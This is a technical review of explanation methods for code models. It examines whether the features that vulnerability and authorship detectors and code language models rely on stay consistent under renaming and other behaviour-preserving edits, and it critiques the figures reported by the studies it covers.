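| Layers in DL-CAIS | Classifier accuracy | Consistency, Robin | Consistency, Zou and colleagues | Prediction repeated, Robin | Prediction repeated, Zou and colleagues |
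|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 88.2% | 0.928 | 0.368 | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Convolutional | 91.2% | 0.492 | 0.381 | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| MLP | 90.7% | 0.330 | 0.306 | 63.2% | 20.1% |

All three classifiers are about equally accurate, but Robin's consistency falls by almost two thirds from the recurrent version to the MLP, where its lead nearly disappears. Its fidelity rises, so Robin is most consistent on the classifier for which its ten features are least sufficient. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but the 0.928 is clearly not typical of Robin.

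The MLP results also probably contain an error. The scores for LIME and LEMNA match those for the recurrent version to four decimal places. Two different classifiers are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so someone may have copied the numbers from one set of results to the other. Robin's reported average advantage on the two modified networks, a factor of 10.05, depends on these scores.

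### Whether Robin's features explain the classifier

Preserving the prediction in only 13.7 per cent of cases is a poor result for an explainer, although the rate with random features is just 2 per cent. The percentages for DL-CAIS fit a test set of 204 programs, so 13.7 per cent means 28 programs. Li and colleagues give more weight to another measure of fidelity, for which they train a new approximator on the marked features alone and count how often its label matches the one the original classifier gives the whole program. By this measure Robin reaches 92.7 per cent on DL-CAIS and 83.7 per cent on TBCNN.

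They attribute such gaps to the unusual form of the reduced inputs. DL-CAIS learned from complete programs and may fail when 790 of 800 features are missing, even if the remaining ten are the right ones, whereas the approximator was trained on such inputs. This argument is reasonable, but the high score also has a less flattering explanation.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that an explainer trained together with a predictor can encode the answer in its choice of features. In one example, the explainer L2X selects a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor names the digit from that pixel with 96 per cent accuracy. The pixel's value alone can't contain that much information. The explainer recognises the digit from the whole image and selects a different pixel for each digit, and the predictor learns which pixel stands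 for which digit. Training a new predictor on the selected features doesn't reveal this, because the new predictor can learn the same pairing of pixels and digits.

Robin could do something similar. Both of its classifiers have fewer classes than input features, so the choice of marked features could encode the class. An encoding of the author would also be steady, since the test keeps only edited copies with the same predicted author. Robin has one safeguard that L2X lacks. The input to the approximator that gets the unmarked features shows which ones are missing, so this approximator could use the encoding too. That would lower L_u, which the explainer is trained to keep high. But the safeguard is weak, because this approximator still gets 790 of the 800 features and can probably identify the author without the encoding.

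The results for the other two networks count against this interpretation. Their new approximators agree with the classifier even more often (99.5 per cent for the convolutional version and 97.1 per cent for the MLP), but the explanations are much less steady than they would be if the explainers were using a simple code. Li and colleagues trained their approximators only on features that the explainers had selected, so the approximators had the chance to learn such a code. Jethani and colleagues offer a method that could settle the matter. They train the evaluating predictor on random selections, keeping each feature with a probability of one half, so it cannot learn an explainer's code.

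A third test in the Robin paper is less informative. Li and colleagues removed the least important features and compared the accuracy of the classifier and a retrained copy. They took a small gap to mean that strange inputs hardly affect the explainer. On DL-CAIS, the average gap was 0.103 for Robin and 0.136 for LEMNA. Random selection had a slightly smaller gap than Robin, 0.099, so a good result doesn't require a good explainer.

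Li and colleagues didn't test Robin on graph-based classifiers or pretrained models such as CodeBERT, so its effect on the vulnerability detectors discussed earlier is unknown. Because an edit can add or remove nodes in those detectors' inputs, L_diff would also need a reliable way to match statements between versions of the code.

### Coca: training detectors on edited code

Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Coca* that if renaming a variable can mislead a detector, its explanations may reveal spurious patterns even when the verdict is correct. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a verdict in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*. A CodeBERT detector correctly flagged a function whose vulnerability is on line 4, but lines 3 and 5 drove the prediction.

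Coca trains graph-based detectors on functions and their edited copies. It uses six kinds of edit:

- renaming functions or variables
- swapping the operands of logical expressions
- swapping independent statements
- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- swapping the two branches of an `if` and negating its condition
- turning a `switch` into `if` statements

Coca applies each kind with a probability of one half, which makes three per function on average. The detector then learns by contrast. For every function it computes one vector, and the training moves the vectors of a function and its edited copy closer together while pushing those of other functions away. A second term does the same with labels, drawing vulnerable functions towards other vulnerable ones and harmless functions towards other harmless ones. The full loss is

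L = (1 − λ)L_self + λL_sup,

where L_self is the term for edited copies, L_sup the term for labels, and λ sets the balance. Afterwards Coca freezes this part of the detector and trains a classifier on top of it.

Coca also has its own explainer, which searches for the smallest set of statements that is enough for the detector to make the same prediction and whose removal changes that prediction. It runs this search separately for each function, as GNNExplainer does, so it lacks the feature that seems to have helped Robin most.

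Cao and colleagues trained and tested three detectors on 335,671 functions, of which 9 per cent are vulnerable. They evaluated the explanations on 10,000 correctly detected functions from D2A, a dataset that marks the statements leading to each vulnerability. The localisation scores in the table are average Jaccard scores for Coca's explainer, in per cent.

| Detector | F1, ordinary training | F1, Coca training | Localisation, ordinary training | Localisation, Coca training |
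|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 32.0 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 39.6 |
| Reveal | 34.6 | 38.1 | 34.4 | 45.0 |
| DeepWukong | 27.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

Localisation improved by 8 to 11 points without any change to the explainer. Explanations from IVDetect, which uses GNNExplainer, improved too, from 17.1 to 25.2. This is good evidence that the detector's training affects what an explainer finds.

It is less clear that the edits caused the improvement. When Cao and colleagues trained only with terms like L_self, which bring edited copies together but ignore the labels, all three detectors did worse than with ordinary training. Reveal's F1 score, for example, fell to 29.0 or 31.8, depending on the exact formula. The researchers suggest that the later training on labels undoes what the detector has learned from the edits. The improvement appears only when the label term is included, and they don't report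 a version with the label term but no edited copies.

Cao and colleagues didn't measure consistency under edits. They plan to use "Consistency and Stability" in future work, terms that Hu and colleagues use for agreement between explainers and agreement between retrained models. Better localisation doesn't imply such consistency, because two explanations can each contain half of the vulnerable statements and have none in common. Cao and colleagues also don't report how often the retrained detectors keep their verdict after an edit, which would be the most direct test of the training. *LLMxCPG* (2025) presents a detector that combines code graphs with a language model, and includes a test of this kind that covers only verdicts. After four types of edit, the F1 score rose slightly on one dataset, while on another precision fell and recall rose.

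Another reason to doubt that Coca's training would carry over to explanations is that the contrast acts on one vector for the whole function. Two versions of a function can have nearly the same overall vector even if the vectors of their statements, which the explanation depends on, differ. Near-invariance wasn't enough to steady the explanations of Crabbé and van der Schaar's image and heartbeat networks. Code models may behave differently, but finding out would require running the explainer on edited functions.

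### VISION: pairs with opposite labels

Behaviour-preserving edits teach a detector which changes to ignore. *VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) instead trains a detector on counterfactuals, which are functions minimally altered so that their label flips. For example, replacing the fixed text in `strcpy(dest, "fixed_string")` with `user_input` turns a safe call into a vulnerable one. Both versions contain the name `dest`, so a detector that relies on that name can't tell them apart.

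Egea and colleagues selected functions related to CWE-20, the category for programs that fail to check their input, from PrimeVul, a vulnerability dataset. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each function as a counterfactual with the opposite label. After discarding faulty results, they had 13,778 pairs. They trained Devign on different mixtures of originals and counterfactuals, and explained its predictions with Illuminati, an explainer for graph networks in security.

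| Originals / counterfactuals in training (%) | Accuracy | Both functions of a pair correct | Variation of explanations among vulnerable functions | Distance between the classes' average explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.0103 | 0.0006 |
| 60 / 40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.0103 | 0.0001 |
| 50 / 50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.0103 | 0.0016 |
| 0 / 100 | 79.9% | 41.5% | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |

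The accuracy figures need caution because a detector could score well just by recognising which functions the language model rewrote. Of the 13,778 originals, 13,349 are harmless, so the same number of counterfactuals are vulnerable. A detector that called every rewritten function vulnerable and every original harmless would be right for about 97 per cent of the whole collection. Egea and colleagues discourage this shortcut in training by repeating examples of the rarer kinds, but they have only 429 vulnerable originals to repeat, so a detector could memorise many of them and still use the shortcut for the rest. The test set contains each original with its counterfactual, so the shortcut would work there too. The rewriting may also be easy to spot. One published counterfactual includes a comment that it introduces a vulnerability, although the code graph may leave comments out.

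The same imbalance explains the low starting point. GPT-4o-mini produced nearly all the vulnerable functions in the test, and the detector trained only on originals had no such functions in its training data.

The last two columns are the paper's general measures of explanation quality, and neither measures consistency under edits. The variation is measured across different functions with the same label, on the reasoning that a detector with sound reasons should explain similar cases similarly. But different functions have their bugs in different places, so some variation is necessary. The variation also hardly changes while accuracy nearly doubles. Egea and colleagues point out that the distance between the two classes is largest for the equal mixture, but it is smallest in the table for the mixture with the best accuracy.

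They also remove nodes from a single function, one at a time, and show how its explanations change. For the detector trained only on originals, the scores depended heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the vulnerability. After training on the equal mixture, they depended more on the array access that causes the vulnerability. This suggests that the detector trained on the mixture relies on more relevant code, at least for this function. Removing a node isn't a behaviour-preserving edit, though.

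In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why training on opposite labels isn't enough. A detector should give a lower vulnerability score after a repair and keep the same decision after an irrelevant change, but it can fail at both. When they inserted comments without any words into a vulnerable function, CodeBERT's score rose above the alarm threshold, because the detector had learned that longer functions are more often vulnerable. Repairs usually add code, so it often gave the repaired version the higher score. Among repairs that lengthened the function by more than 15 per cent, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 25.8 per cent of pairs.

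Their own method, CFVul, trains on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions but gives both versions the same stated length. When it judges a new function, it averages its scores over several fixed lengths. This raised the figure to 48.4 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Bian and colleagues look only at scores and verdicts, so again we don't know whether the explanations became steadier.

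Robin rewards steady explanations but doesn't change the classifier, while Coca and VISION change the detector but train it without using explanations. For images, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the classifier itself to have steady explanations, so that the regions behind its decision move with the picture when the picture is transformed. A version for code would add a term like L_diff to the detector's loss. The detector would then have to base its verdict on the same statements before and after a renaming, instead of leaving the explainer to make the two explanations look alike.

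## Code language models: token scores, internal features and written explanations

Language models process a function as a sequence of tokens, so an edit has no code graph to change. It can still lengthen the sequence, move tokens to other positions and change how names are split into tokens. Language models also allow more kinds of explanation than graph-based detectors do. A tester can score the input tokens, look for features in the network's internal vectors, or prompt the model to generate a written explanation.

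Each kind of explanation needs its own version of the test. The tester can compare token scores in the same way as node scores after matching the old tokens with the new ones. An internal feature usually comes from many programs, so the tester checks whether it still responds to the same things in edited code. Two written explanations can differ in nearly every word and still give the same program statement as the reason.

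### Token scores

Names complicate the matching because tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often split them. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) note in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* that DeepSeek-Coder's tokeniser cuts `addTwoNumbers` into four pieces and Code Llama's cuts it into three. Suppose an explainer scores `len` at 0.3 in the function `store`. If `len` is then renamed `payloadLength`, the tokeniser may split the new name into two pieces that score 0.15 each. The variable matters as much as before, but both pieces may now fall outside the top-k explanation. A tester can avoid this by adding up the scores within each statement and comparing statements.

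Dipongkor and colleagues used token scores to study how language models recognise a program's author. They fine-tuned seven models on about 12,000 code samples from 463 developers and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients. They sorted the tokens into 14 syntax categories, such as identifiers, keywords and comments, and averaged the scores in each. The table shows the results alongside the share of behaviour-preserving edits that made each model name the wrong author. PbNN is an older network derived from code2vec. The last column covers only samples that all the language models had attributed correctly, and the study reports these figures for six models.

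| Model | Parameters | Categories with the highest scores | Author changed (%) | Author changed, same samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | spread over many | 15.7 | 11.0 |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | spread over many | 16.6 | 11.2 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | spread over many | 17.8 | 13.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | spread over many | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | identifiers, special tokens | 25.4 | 16.1 |
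| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | special tokens, modifiers | 28.7 | 19.2 |
| PbNN | | preprocessor lines, comments | 42.2 | |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | keywords | 56.6 | |

Dipongkor and colleagues argue that spreading scores across many categories protects a model, because an edit changes only some categories and the model can rely on the rest. But by their count the median edit changes 11 of the 14 categories, leaving few to rely on. The four models with spread-out scores are also the four smallest language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of spreading from that of size. Code Llama is a special case, because the researchers had enough memory to train only 0.24 per cent of its parameters.

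The choice of new names strongly affected how often predictions changed. When GPT-4 renamed the variables, the five smallest language models changed their prediction in 18 to 25 per cent of cases. ALERT, an attack that uses the model itself to decide which variables to rename and what to call them, succeeded in 67 to 80 per cent. These figures measure changes in predictions rather than explanations, but they make it risky to judge an explainer by a single renaming of each function, as the 2023 experiment on graph-based detectors did.

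The two ContraBERT models are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with extra contrastive training, similar to Coca's, on edited copies of code. That training included renamed variables and reordered statements, and the ContraBERT models kept the same prediction more often than the original models under both edits. Across all 28 edits in the study, the advantage was small, at 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

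These results don't measure whether explanations stay consistent under edits, because the token scores come from unedited samples and Dipongkor and colleagues don't compare them with scores for the edited copies. UniXcoder evidently relies on identifiers, but we can't tell what it relies on when a renaming leaves its prediction unchanged. A correct explanation may also have to change when an edit alters the author's style, as with DL-CAIS, the authorship classifier in the Robin experiments.

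The study compares explanations of different programs by the same author. The top 30 per cent of tokens overlapped by 84 to 94 per cent, far more than for any explainer when Hu and colleagues renamed variables. But most programs in a language contain tokens like `int` and brackets, so a high overlap is easy to reach. The study gives no overlap score for different authors, only word clouds and a map of clusters. The subtraction that Fan and colleagues used for Android malware would show how much of this overlap is specific to an author.

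### Irrelevant material as a check on the explainer

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, present FeatureSHAP, which avoids scattered token scores by scoring larger units. It divides source code into the function's header and its top-level statements, and written instructions into short passages. It removes different combinations of these units, runs the model each time and measures how similar the new output is to the original. It then estimates a Shapley value for each unit from these similarities. It also works on models whose internals are secret, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Scoring whole statements should make explanations easier to match after a renaming, because a longer name adds tokens but no statements.

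Vitale and colleagues tested it by inserting material that did not change the model's output. In one version, they added a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, to a programming task or to a function that the model had to summarise. They kept a case only if the output stayed the same, character for character. A good explainer should give the inserted material a score near zero, because it made no difference.

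Across four language models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted nonsense an average of 0.01 to 0.05 of the total score, while an explainer that assigned scores at random gave it 0.16 to 0.19. FeatureSHAP's median share was zero in every case. In a harder version of the test, the inserted unit came from another example in the same dataset, and FeatureSHAP's average shares stayed between 0.009 and 0.035.

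The harder version also compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which received the prompt, the output and the list of units, and guessed how important each unit was. GPT-5-mini could not check its guesses against the model it was explaining, yet its average scores for the irrelevant unit were between 0.014 and 0.031. When explaining GPT-4.1-nano, its averages were lower than FeatureSHAP's in both tasks, though the difference in code generation was not statistically significant. An explainer can therefore do well on this test just by recognising what is off topic, so a good result is weak evidence that it captures the model's behaviour.

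The selection of cases makes the test even easier. FeatureSHAP scores a unit by how the output changes when the unit is missing, and the filter keeps only cases in which removing the inserted unit from the full prompt changes nothing. In an exact Shapley value for n units, this comparison has a weight of 1/n, and the other comparisons, in which more units are missing, could still give the inserted unit a nonzero score. Vitale and colleagues describe their calculation as exact in one place but report a sampling ratio of zero in another. If they removed only one unit at a time, FeatureSHAP was almost certain to pass the test.

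Unlike a comparison of two explanations, this kind of check uses only the score of the insertion, whose correct value the tester knows. In the worked example with three statements, the contribution method would pass because it gave the unused declaration no credit, even though the insertion changed its top-ranked statement. Scoring by removal gave the declaration credit but kept the same top-ranked statement, so an explainer can pass either test and fail the other.

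Vitale and colleagues could have run the second test with what they already had, by applying FeatureSHAP to each input with and without the insertion and comparing the scores of the original units. For code, they would also have needed different insertions, because a sentence about zebras in the middle of a Python function normally stops it from running. Their test therefore holds the model's output constant but not the program's behaviour.

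### Clusters of internal vectors

A language model represents each token as a vector that depends on both the token and the surrounding code. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* groups these vectors into 350 clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. One cluster contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, which suggests that the model represents mathematical functions in similar ways.

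To measure how much an edit disturbs the clusters, the researchers pair each old cluster with a new one so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They then calculate a sensitivity index,

CSI = 1 − (1/K) Σ J(cᵢ, c′ᵢ),

where K is the number of clusters, J the Jaccard score, and c′ᵢ the new cluster paired with the old cluster cᵢ. An index of 0 means that the clusters are identical, and 1 that no pair shares a token.

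| Edit | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Substitute canonical identifiers | 0.00 |
| Negate Boolean expressions | 0.23 |
| Introduce pointers | 0.27 |
| Turn `switch` into conditionals | 0.30 |
| Change a variable's scope | 0.32 |
| Rename identifiers | 0.32 |
| Change the case of identifiers | 0.33 |
| Change the case minimally | 0.33 |
| Insert statements that do nothing | 0.42 |
| Insert instrumentation | 0.44 |
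| Randomise the order of statements | 0.47 |

The paper's abstract gives an average index of 0.288, but this includes three rows for fine-tuned models, two of which have an index of exactly 0. The eleven edits alone average 0.312. It isn't clear what the fine-tuned rows compare. If they compare each fine-tuned model with the original, the zeros contradict the paper's finding that training CodeBERT to recognise programming languages reduced the share of clusters whose tokens have a common prefix from 32.9 to 12.3 per cent.

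Inserted code disturbs the clusters more than renaming does. Similarly, the explanations of graph-based detectors changed most once the edits included junk code. Reordering has the largest effect, perhaps because a language model receives the position of every token, unlike a GNN that reads only the program dependence graph. However, a truly random order would break most programs, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers preserved the programs' behaviour.

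The values for renaming are hard to interpret because the definition counts shared tokens without specifying whether a renamed variable is still the same token. Suppose a cluster contains `len`, `size` and `count`, and a renaming turns `len` into `d`. If the model puts `d` in the same cluster, its grouping hasn't changed, but a comparison by spelling gives two shared tokens out of four, a Jaccard score of 0.5. Some of the 0.32 could therefore come from the new spellings alone. The clustering method can also give different results from different starting points, and the paper reports no repeat runs on unedited code.

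According to the paper, the clusters are robust to superficial changes, "unlike token-level saliency methods, which often fluctuate under such edits". It reports no measurement of token scores under edits to support this contrast, although the researchers ran Integrated Gradients on the same models.

Their method for explaining a single prediction depends on those token scores. It selects the tokens that account for half of the total score and looks up the cluster each one belongs to. If an edit changes which tokens Integrated Gradients selects, the explanation may name different concepts even if the clusters are stable. But the explanation could also be more stable than the token scores, since one token may replace another from the same cluster. Running the whole method on edited code would show which is the case.

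### Variable roles and edits that should matter

A feature that ignores names may ignore the program's behaviour as well. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested for both by combining renamings with edits that do change what a variable is for. They used a list of eleven variable roles from research on how people understand programs. For example, `best` in this loop is a "most-wanted holder", a variable that keeps the best value so far:

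```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] < best) best = a[i];
```

Renaming `best` leaves its role alone. Deleting the `if` test turns it into a "most-recent holder", which keeps whatever value came last.

Vasson and colleagues trained probes, simple linear models that predict whether a variable has the role, on the internal vectors of five language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a variable with the role gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the target variable a neutral name lowered AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, so the renaming had removed the name's information about the role. The other names and the comments were unchanged and may still have helped the probes.

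The probes did worse on edits that remove a role. The edit lowered their score in 81 to 88 per cent of 1,698 pairs, but they still labelled 68 to 71 per cent of the edited versions as having the role. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on originals and on edited versions, was 0.61 to 0.64, which implies that they labelled at least 90 per cent of the originals as having the role. The probes seem to respond largely to the surrounding code, which still resembles code where the role occurs.

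An explanation of a bug therefore needs to do more than stay the same when variables are renamed. If it would also stay the same after the bug was fixed, a programmer can't learn anything about the bug from it. Tests of explainers could likewise pair a renaming, which should leave the explanation unchanged, with a small change of behaviour, which should alter the verdict or the reasons for it.

Many individual results can also change when the average changes little. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* reports that, after a renaming in hardware code, one model's accuracy rose by 9.8 points, although 19.5 per cent of the answers it had previously got right became wrong. Similarly, many variables could change rank while AUROC drops by only one point, so testers should also report how many individual results changed.

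Researchers often look for internal features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. Vasson and colleagues found that this loses part of the signal. Probes on the rewritten vectors were 4.0 to 12.3 points worse at ranking originals above edited versions, and single features were worse still, at 62 to 71 per cent. Accuracy depended even more on where the probes read the vector. At one layer, they ranked 86 to 92 per cent of the pairs correctly when they read an extra mention of the variable inserted after the relevant code, but only 50 to 59 per cent, hardly better than guessing, at the variable's own position. This kind of language model processes code from left to right, so at that point it often hasn't reached the code that determines the variable's role.

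Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the models use it, Vasson and colleagues removed features associated with a role while three of the models wrote programs. In the largest model, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Removing random features eliminated the role and left a passing program about as often, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the features control roles rather than the general ability to write working code. This matters for explanations because a feature that the model represents but doesn't use is not part of the reason for its verdict.

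### Reasons that the model writes out

Most people who use a language model to find vulnerabilities see its written reasons, which can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In an example from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function as vulnerable. The bug was a call to `strncpy` that reads past the end of its source. The model attributed the bug to a later `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice, so a programmer who followed its advice would have left the bug in place.

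Lu and colleagues measured how often language models reach a correct verdict about a vulnerability but give the wrong root cause. They gave 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions to ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Each model had to return a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 accepted the root cause if it described the same cause as a reference that the researchers had checked by hand. A manual review of 400 judgements found that GPT-5 was wrong in 9 per cent of its rejections and 1.5 per cent of its acceptances. Overall, 30.3 per cent of the correct verdicts came with a wrong root cause.

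For the test with edits, the researchers switched to 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small examples with known flaws. They removed comments and names that revealed the answer, then applied 26 kinds of edit, including renaming and dead code. They did not change the lines that cause the vulnerability. Each edited program had to compile, and two of the researchers checked that it still behaved the same way.

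The reasoning score is an F1 score that counts a vulnerable program as found only if the model flags it and gives the right root cause. Unlike the basic prompt, the guided prompt names the type of vulnerability to look for. The first row shows averages calculated from the ten models' scores.

| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, edited | Guided prompt, original | Guided prompt, edited |
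|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |

Lu and colleagues report average score drops of "26.7%" under the basic prompt and "14.5%" under the guided one. These are percentage points. In relative terms, the average fell by half and by nearly a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 lost two thirds of their score with the basic prompt but much less with the guided one, so they could evidently still explain most of the flaws in edited code when the prompt specified what kind to look for.

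Claude Sonnet 4 improved under the guided prompt. Lu and colleagues found that it recognised the inserted changes, and suggest that its training included a defence against such edits. However, its precision and recall imply that its correct findings rose from 26 to 41 and its false alarms from 25 to 49, so a simpler explanation may be that it treated odd-looking code as suspicious.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The paper doesn't make clear whether the original programs were scored before or after the telltale comments and names were removed. If they were scored before, part of the drop is due to the lost hints. The recall figures also fit 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the edited one, although the edits should not have changed the number. That difference is much too small to explain the result. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper doesn't separate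 the effect of renaming from the effects of the other 25 edits.

The study also lets the model's verdict change, whereas tests of explainers normally hold it fixed. An edited program counts as missed whether the model calls it safe or flags it for the wrong reason. Some of the drop therefore reflects changed verdicts, and the results for edited code don't show how much. Studies of whole agents have the same limitation when they count only successes. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the success rate fell from 32.8 to 20.4 per cent after code changes.

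More fundamentally, the score measures whether reasons are correct, not whether they stay the same. A model that cites the same harmless `sprintf` before and after a renaming is consistent but scores zero both times. Conversely, a model might attribute the overflow in `store` to `len = n + 1` before the renaming and to `memcpy(a, b, d)` after it. GPT-5 might classify both explanations as describing the same root cause, even though they cite different statements.

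To measure consistency, a tester could ask the model to list the lines it relies on, match them across the two versions and calculate a Dice score. Only pairs with the same verdict should count. The tester would also have to ask about the unedited program more than once, because language models often answer the same question differently. Lu and colleagues developed DAGVul, a model whose reasoning format would suit this comparison. It writes its reasoning as a graph that starts from plain facts about the code, such as the size of a buffer, and every later step has to name the steps it depends on. A tester could compare the starting facts before and after an edit without interpreting free text.

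Even if a model consistently listed the correct lines, the list would not show which lines produced the verdict. Token scores and Shapley values come from measuring the model's gradients or how its output changes when part of the input is removed, whereas a written reason is more output from the same model. The model may have recognised a flaw from a familiar pattern of names and then produced the textbook explanation for that kind of flaw. If it writes the verdict before the reason, as in the `strncpy` example, the reason can't have influenced the verdict, though some models do reason at length before they answer.

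An explainer that works on inputs and outputs could check this by treating the verdict as the output, scoring every statement as FeatureSHAP does, and testing whether the statements cited in the written reason have high scores. If the written reason cites `len = n + 1` but the verdict depends mostly on the name `buf`, the two explanations will disagree, and renaming `buf` may change the verdict even though the written reason does not mention that name.

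## What a changed explanation says about the explainer and the model

When an explanation changes after a renaming, researchers usually count the change against the explainer. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. The original program and the renamed one behave alike.
2. The model gives both the same label.
3. So the model bases both labels on the same statements.
4. So a good explainer names the same statements both times.

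Testers can check the first two steps, at least roughly, but the third is an inference that doesn't follow from them. Two programs can behave the same and get the same label even though the model relied on different parts of its input for each.

### Two routes to one label

A very simple detector might apply two rules to the function `store`. It adds 0.6 to the score if the name `len` appears in a call to `memcpy`, and 0.5 if the code adds one to a value that later serves as a size. It flags every function that scores above 0.4.

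| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, `memcpy(buf, src, len)` | 0.6 | 0 |
| Assignment, `len = n + 1` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Label | vulnerable | vulnerable |

The label stays the same, but the main reason for it changes. An explainer that reports the single most important statement should name the copy before the renaming and the assignment afterwards. Its overlap score would be 0, although it was right both times. An explainer that named the assignment both times would score 1 and be wrong about the original. (A programmer might still prefer it, since the mistake is in the assignment.)

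The fourth step can fail even when the third holds. In the original, either statement alone is enough for the label, so an explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient set can correctly return either one.

If real networks use names at all, some of their labels will stay the same after a renaming only because the networks then rely on other evidence, even though they don't contain two neat rules.

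### How far code models depend on names and layout

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) showed that the vulnerability detectors of that time relied heavily on features unrelated to vulnerabilities. They applied eleven behaviour-preserving edits to the test data of six language-model detectors, including CodeBERT. The average losses were small, at 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and 4.3 points of F1 score on another. But when the detectors had to tell vulnerable functions from patched versions of the same functions, their average accuracy was worse than guessing. The features they relied on were mostly still present after the patch. Risse and Böhme measured performance and did not examine explanations.

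In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect from code layout. They reformatted functions from Big-Vul in four common styles using a standard formatter, which changes little more than spaces and line breaks. They also made versions with random variable names and no comments, and obfuscated versions with added statements and rewritten numbers. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on vulnerable and on non-vulnerable functions, so guessing scores 50. The ranges cover different styles or layouts.

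| Detector | Original | Restyled | Random names, no comments | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (language model) | 94.6 | 59.0–59.2 | 50.7–54.2 | 37.1–53.6 |
| LineVul (language model) | 93.1 | 57.7–59.0 | 49.5–50.4 | 40.6–52.1 |
| StackLSTM (recurrent network) | 62.8 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 50.7–53.1 |
| Reveal (GNN) | 63.6 | 63.4–63.6 | 62.3–62.9 | 49.8–50.5 |
| CGIN (GNN) | 61.6 | 60.4–63.4 | 58.0–58.5 | 55.3–59.4 |

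The two language models lost about 35 points when only the layout changed, and with random names they did little or no better than chance. Imgrund and colleagues suggest this is because software projects differ in coding style, so if one project contributes more vulnerable functions than another, its style predicts the label. These figures measure performance, not explanations. The researchers also measured how well the detectors located vulnerable lines after restyling, but not whether they picked the same lines as before.

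Newer results show that models still depend on the surface of the code, though not always on the same features. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 clone detectors with 51 kinds of edit. Among the detectors that use tokens, trees or graphs, 25 combinations of detector and dataset began with an F1 score above 90 per cent, and 21 of these lost at least 10 points when all 51 edits were combined. CodeBERT's score fell from 94.1 to 19.9 per cent on one collection of contest programs. On a collection of C programs, rewriting constants, for example `5` as `(5+0)`, lowered scores more than renaming or any other group of edits for all nine detectors with results. This study, too, measured only performance.

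The evidence closest to the two-route case comes from Shen, Xi and colleagues (September 2026), though they used older language models. They showed each model a function with two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to a different function, and asked which description fitted. They then replaced the names in the code, either with placeholders such as `var0` or with names from the other function.

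| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The last three models did just as well with placeholders, so they hardly needed the names. Yet when the names conflicted with the code, they chose the description that matched the names in 21 to 27 per cent of cases. They probably relied on the original names for some of their correct answers, then reached the same answers from the code when the names were replaced with placeholders. A test that compared only the answers would not detect this change. Shen and colleagues measured the models' outputs and did not explain them.

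In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete a function that computes how far numbers lie from their mean on average. The model completed it correctly when the function had its original names or placeholders. With names such as `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts odd and even numbers, although the first line still calculated a mean.

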